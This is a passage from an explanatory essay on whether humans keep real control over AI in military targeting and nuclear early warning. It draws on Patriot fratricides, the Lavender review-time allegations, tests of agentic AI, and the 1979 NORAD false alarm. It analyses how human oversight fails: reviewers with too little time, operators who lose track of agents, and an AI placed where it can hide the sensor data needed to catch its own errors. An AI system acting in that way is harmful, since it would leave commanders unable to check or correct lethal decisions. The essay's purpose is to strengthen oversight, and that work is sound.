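In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American crews operating the Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, although they had full authority to hold their fire. Patriot's software classifies objects on radar and recommends which to attack. It was conventional automation rather than modern AI, but the crews were in much the same position as an officer who approves an AI's target today.

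On 23 March a Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both of its crew. The British board of inquiry found that the software had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar. The equipment that should have identified the jet as friendly by radio signal had probably failed. The battery was missing much of its communications equipment, so its operators couldn't see the wider picture of the airspace. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, and their training had not focused on recognising false alarms.

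Ten days later another battery shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that crews were by then keeping their launchers on standby as a precaution. When a missile appeared to be approaching, a commander ordered the launchers to "ready". The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. Standby was a reasonable safe state, but people could take the launchers out of it without realising that this also gave the system permission to fire.

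The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties during the campaign, while Iraq had launched nine ballistic missiles at areas that Patriot defended. If the software had misclassified only one sortie in 10,000 as a missile, it would still have produced about four false targets alongside the nine real ones. A crew trained mainly to shoot down missiles would be badly prepared to operate among so many friendly aircraft.

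An exercise with simulated missiles could have revealed most of this without a war. The organisers could have cut a battery off from its headquarters and flown a friendly jet towards it with a dead transponder. A single mistake by the crew would have been a strong defeater for any claim that operators were in control.

### Review time in AI-supported targeting

In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, in which AI agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, note that the announcement included a promise of "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". In September witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, Oliverio (2026) reports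 for Military Times in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The hearing shows that informed people are worried, but it does not show how long reviewers take or how many errors they miss.

Oliverio links the warning to earlier coverage of a deadly strike on a school in Iran, which had drawn attention to the Pentagon's use of AI in targeting. To use the strike as evidence against human review, critics would have to show that an AI proposed the target or supplied the mistaken information, that a person reviewed the AI's output, and that the reviewer could have found the error with more time or another source. If the mistake came from an old database that everyone trusted, more time to check the same database might not have revealed it.

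In the best-known allegation about review time, the magazine +972 reported in April 2024 that anonymous Israeli intelligence officers had spent about 20 seconds on each person a program called Lavender marked as a militant, mostly to confirm that the target was male. The officers also said the army knew the program was wrong about one time in ten. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants, described its systems as tools that help analysts, and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. Outsiders can't settle the dispute without the records, and the rules alone don't show that analysts had time to follow them.

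No public figure establishes how many minutes American reviewers spend on a proposed target, or what share of wrong proposals they reject. A reviewer with security clearance could put an upper limit on the first number without opening a single target file:

average review time ≤ number of reviewers × minutes on shift ÷ number of proposals

Suppose a headquarters has six reviewers on a 12-hour shift, for a total of 4,320 minutes. If the AI proposes 900 targets, they have at most 4.8 minutes for each. If an experienced analyst needs 20 minutes to check a target against a second source, the team can properly check at most 216, so an assessor can tell without an experiment that a claim to verify all 900 is false. If the AI proposed only 100 targets, the team would have enough time, but someone would still have to test whether it used that time well.

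The army could do this by planting errors among archived target files, such as a proposal to strike a barracks that has since become a clinic. The correct answers would have to come from site visits, witnesses or later intelligence. Aerial assessments after a strike are a poor substitute, because an analyst who mistook a clinic for a barracks may repeat the mistake when looking at photographs of the damage.

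### Testing agents in command and control

Archived cases work best for software that takes one image and gives one answer. An AI agent might instead search several databases, have another agent analyse the results and then draft a plan. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight assumptions, in four groups, that military testers make about a system. They concluded that agents weaken all eight.

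| What testers assume | How an agent weakens the assumption | Proposed remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| They can specify the system's behaviour, inputs and connections | It chooses sources and tools while it runs | Approve it for a narrow mission, judge the whole sequence of steps, and enforce limits in software |
| The system stays stable | Its memory grows, its results vary and its goals may shift | Measure the variation between runs, watch for drift and test again |
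| Tests of the parts apply to the whole | Sound outputs from separate agents can conflict, and new behaviour can emerge | Make separate claims about the combination, the interfaces, how errors spread and what emerges |
| People can supervise the system | They lose track of what it is doing and have less time to step in | None assessed, because it would take experiments with people |

The advice to judge a whole sequence of steps matters because each step's output becomes the next step's input. If an agent gets 99% of its steps right and its errors are unrelated, about 18% of its 20-step tasks will contain at least one mistake. Testing single steps would therefore make the agent seem far more reliable than it is for the officer who receives the final plan.

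An agent's choice of sources also undermines the British advice about alternatives to the AI. If the same agent picked the intelligence report and the photograph that appear to confirm each other, their agreement gives the officer little independent confirmation. She needs at least one source that the agent can't select or summarise.

Richard and colleagues locate the weakness in the argument rather than the evidence. The tests may be sound, as the stroke hospital's weekday-morning test was, but they no longer support a claim about the system in the field. They recommend making narrower claims and treating the decision to field a system as ongoing, with monitoring, staged introduction and new tests as the system changes. Where nobody can produce the evidence, somebody should take responsibility for the remaining uncertainty, under conditions that set when the approval expires.

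This is good advice, though many of the remedies depend on immature methods. The review covers only documented practice, so armies may have better methods they keep secret. The larger gap for human control, shown in the last row of the table, is that the paper leaves supervision for later research, partly because people can't learn how far to trust a system until testers have established how it normally performs. An army could adopt all ten of the narrower claims the paper develops and still have no evidence that its officers would catch a bad plan.

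### What a nuclear pledge leaves open

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The pledge is useful because it rules out letting a machine launch them by itself. But it covers only the final decision, and a president making it relies on information that others have already detected, filtered and summarised.

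AI in a warning system could combine satellite and radar readings, discard those it classifies as noise, label the rest "attack, 97% confidence" and put one response at the top of a list. If the president reads the screen and orders that response, a human has made the decision, so both countries have kept their word, even if the software was wrong and there was no attack.

An American policy from 2022 goes further and commits the United States to keeping a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions on nuclear weapons. Britain and France made a similar commitment that year. The word "informing" extends the American commitment to warning. But the policy does not specify what that human must be able to do, so an officer who forwards the AI's assessment without seeing the radar data might satisfy it.

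The Senate committee's draft has the same limit as the pledge by Biden and Xi. It would ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but Liang notes that it omits Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on AI in nuclear targeting. A safety case has to cover the whole path from the sensor to the president, including any parts the law doesn't mention.

### The false alarm of November 1979

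On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence headquarters, the Pentagon and the bomber command showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Test data simulating such an attack had entered the live warning system. The US General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, examined this failure and later ones in its 1981 report, *NORAD's Missile Warning System: What Went Wrong?*

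The crews discovered the error by checking the satellites and radars that would have detected real missiles and finding that none had. This worked because the officers could get the sensor data without going through the faulty display. If the false data had entered at the sensors themselves, the same check would have appeared to confirm the attack.

They only partly limited the effects. Fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard. No one launched a missile, but Soviet commanders who noticed the activity could have mistaken it for preparations for an attack.

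Recovery was the weakest part. The air force built a separate test centre to keep simulated attacks off the live system, but this removed only one cause of false warnings. On 3 June 1980, less than seven months later, a failed computer chip in a communications device made screens show missiles that didn't exist, and bomber crews started their engines. It happened again three days later. The device had been sending messages to the command posts without an adequate check that they matched the warning computers' output. If investigators had asked how any false data could reach a screen, rather than how test data had, they might have found this flaw in time.

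Every alarm of nuclear attack has so far been false, so an officer who dismissed them all would have been right every time but would miss a real attack. The record of past alarms therefore can't show whether crews can tell an attack from a fault or merely find attacks hard to believe.

The 1979 alarm also shows why nobody can test warning crews the way a pharmacy tests its pharmacists. A realistic simulated attack running on the live system caused that alarm, so crews have to practise on separate equipment, where they know the attacks aren't real.

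### Independent sensors, two people and fail-safe reviews

A safety case for nuclear warning therefore needs other evidence, and the strongest candidate is data from a second kind of sensor. Satellites detect the heat of a missile's engines soon after launch, and ground radars detect the missile itself some minutes later. A cloud that reflects sunlight might trigger a false satellite warning but should not affect radar.

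Suppose that each kind of sensor raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. Suppose also that a real attack comes on one day in a million, and that both kinds of sensor would always detect it. These figures are invented.

| What the officers see | Chance that the attack is real |
| --- | --- |
| An alarm from one sensor | About 1% |
| Alarms from both, whose false alarms are unrelated | About 99% |
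| Alarms from both, if one false alarm in 100 has a cause that affects both | About 50% |

A small weakness shared by both sensors reduces near certainty that an attack is real to about even odds. An AI that processes both streams of data could easily be that weakness, because one learned mistake could make it report missiles in each. There have been far too few alarms to measure whether one false alarm in 100 affects both sensors. Engineers would have to support a claim about that rate by tracing the power supplies, software and data links the sensors share, and by deliberately breaking them on a copy of the system. Waiting for the second sensor also takes minutes, and a missile from another continent arrives in about half an hour. One from a submarine near the coast can arrive much sooner.

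A rule that two people must act is easier to check. In an American missile control centre, two officers must turn their keys together, and inspectors can test whether one of them could launch alone. The rule is good evidence of protection against a rogue officer or an accidental launch, but poor evidence that anyone would catch a false warning, because both officers act on the same order and neither sees the sensor data. It also doesn't apply to the president, who can order a launch without anyone else's agreement.

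Two people could add more at the warning stage if they worked from different information. One officer might see the AI's assessment while the other sees only the raw sensor data. Each would record a judgement before they talk to each other. Evaluators could then run an exercise to count how often the second officer rejects a false warning that the first accepts.

In a fail-safe review, experts look for ways nuclear weapons could be used by accident, by mistake or without authority. The United States began one in 1990 under the former diplomat Jeane Kirkpatrick, and afterwards the navy changed its submarines so that crews need a code from outside to launch. One test of a safety case is whether it changed the design, and by that test the submarine change is a good sign. Congress ordered another review in its defense act for 2022.

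Such a review can find defeaters that no exercise includes, and it can examine what would happen if a hacker corrupted the data. But its results stay largely secret, so the public has to trust that the reviewers are competent and that the government will act on what they find. A review also can't be relied on for an AI that was added to the warning system after the review was finished, just as the stroke hospital's old test can't be relied on for a retrained model.

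### The case for and against AI in warning

Supporters argue that AI could give leaders more time. It can combine more data than a crew can read, track manoeuvring missiles, and detect when a reported attack doesn't match other sensor data. It might have flagged both American false alarms within seconds, since the screens didn't match the sensor data. General Anthony Cotton, who then commanded America's nuclear forces, said in October 2024 that AI would improve decision-making but must never make the decisions itself. Rejecting all automation is hardly an option, because warning systems have used computers for more than 60 years.

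Opponents reply that an AI has no real attacks to learn from, so engineers must train it on simulations that contain their own assumptions. An enemy might also study how to deceive it. They often cite the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov, whose satellite system reported five American missiles in September 1983. He judged the alarm false, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles and partly because ground radar showed nothing. An AI trained to recognise launches might have treated the alarm as real. But Petrov later described his decision as partly a guess, and a safety case can't rely on the officer on duty guessing correctly.

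There is also a danger that leaders will use the time AI saves to respond sooner. If the system delivers its assessment five minutes earlier, the president could use those minutes to wait for the radar, which would make a mistake less likely. That benefit is lost if commanders instead plan to respond five minutes earlier.

Much of the disagreement depends on where the AI is placed. If it runs alongside the existing system and alerts the crew when the sensors don't match, the crew still has the existing system when the AI fails. But an AI placed between the sensors and the crew can fail in a way that hides the data they need to detect the failure. The arguments for AI mostly support the first arrangement, and the objections mostly apply to the second. A reviewer can tell which one a country has built by asking what the crew would still see if the AI were turned off.

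### What exercises could show

The claim that people remain in control of targeting or nuclear warning has to be broken into parts, because exercises can provide strong evidence for some parts and almost none for others.

| Subclaim | What an exercise could show | What would rest on judgement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewers reject wrong targets | The share of planted errors they catch at a normal workload | Whether the enemy's deceptions resemble the planted ones |
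| An order to stop reaches the weapon in time | The slowest time in repeated drills, including with failed radios | Whether communications survive a real attack |
| Officers can work without the AI | How they perform with it switched off | Whether they would switch it off in a crisis |
| The sensors fail independently | What happens when engineers break each shared part | Whether they have found all the shared parts |
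| Crews recognise a false nuclear warning | How often they do so in a simulator | How they would act if they believed it was real |
| Leaders wait for confirmation | Whether the procedure leaves time to wait | Whether a frightened president would use it |
| People can undo the harm | How quickly they stop further strikes and trace the fault | Nothing, because nobody can bring back the dead |

A targeting headquarters could run through several hundred archived cases in a few weeks, which would be enough to support a claim about the kinds of error those cases contain. A nuclear warning crew might face only a few dozen simulated alarms in a year. These would be enough to reveal a serious weakness, but too few to show that mistakes are rare.

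Judgement is unavoidable in the right-hand column, but an author can make it open to challenge. The safety case could state that a named general believes no single fault can corrupt both independent sensors, rather than that the sensors "ensure" reliable warning. It could also give her reasons, list what engineers examined and set a date for the next review. A security-cleared reviewer from outside her command should then try to prove her wrong. If nobody with authority over the system will sign such a statement, the AI should stay out of the path between the sensors and the crew.
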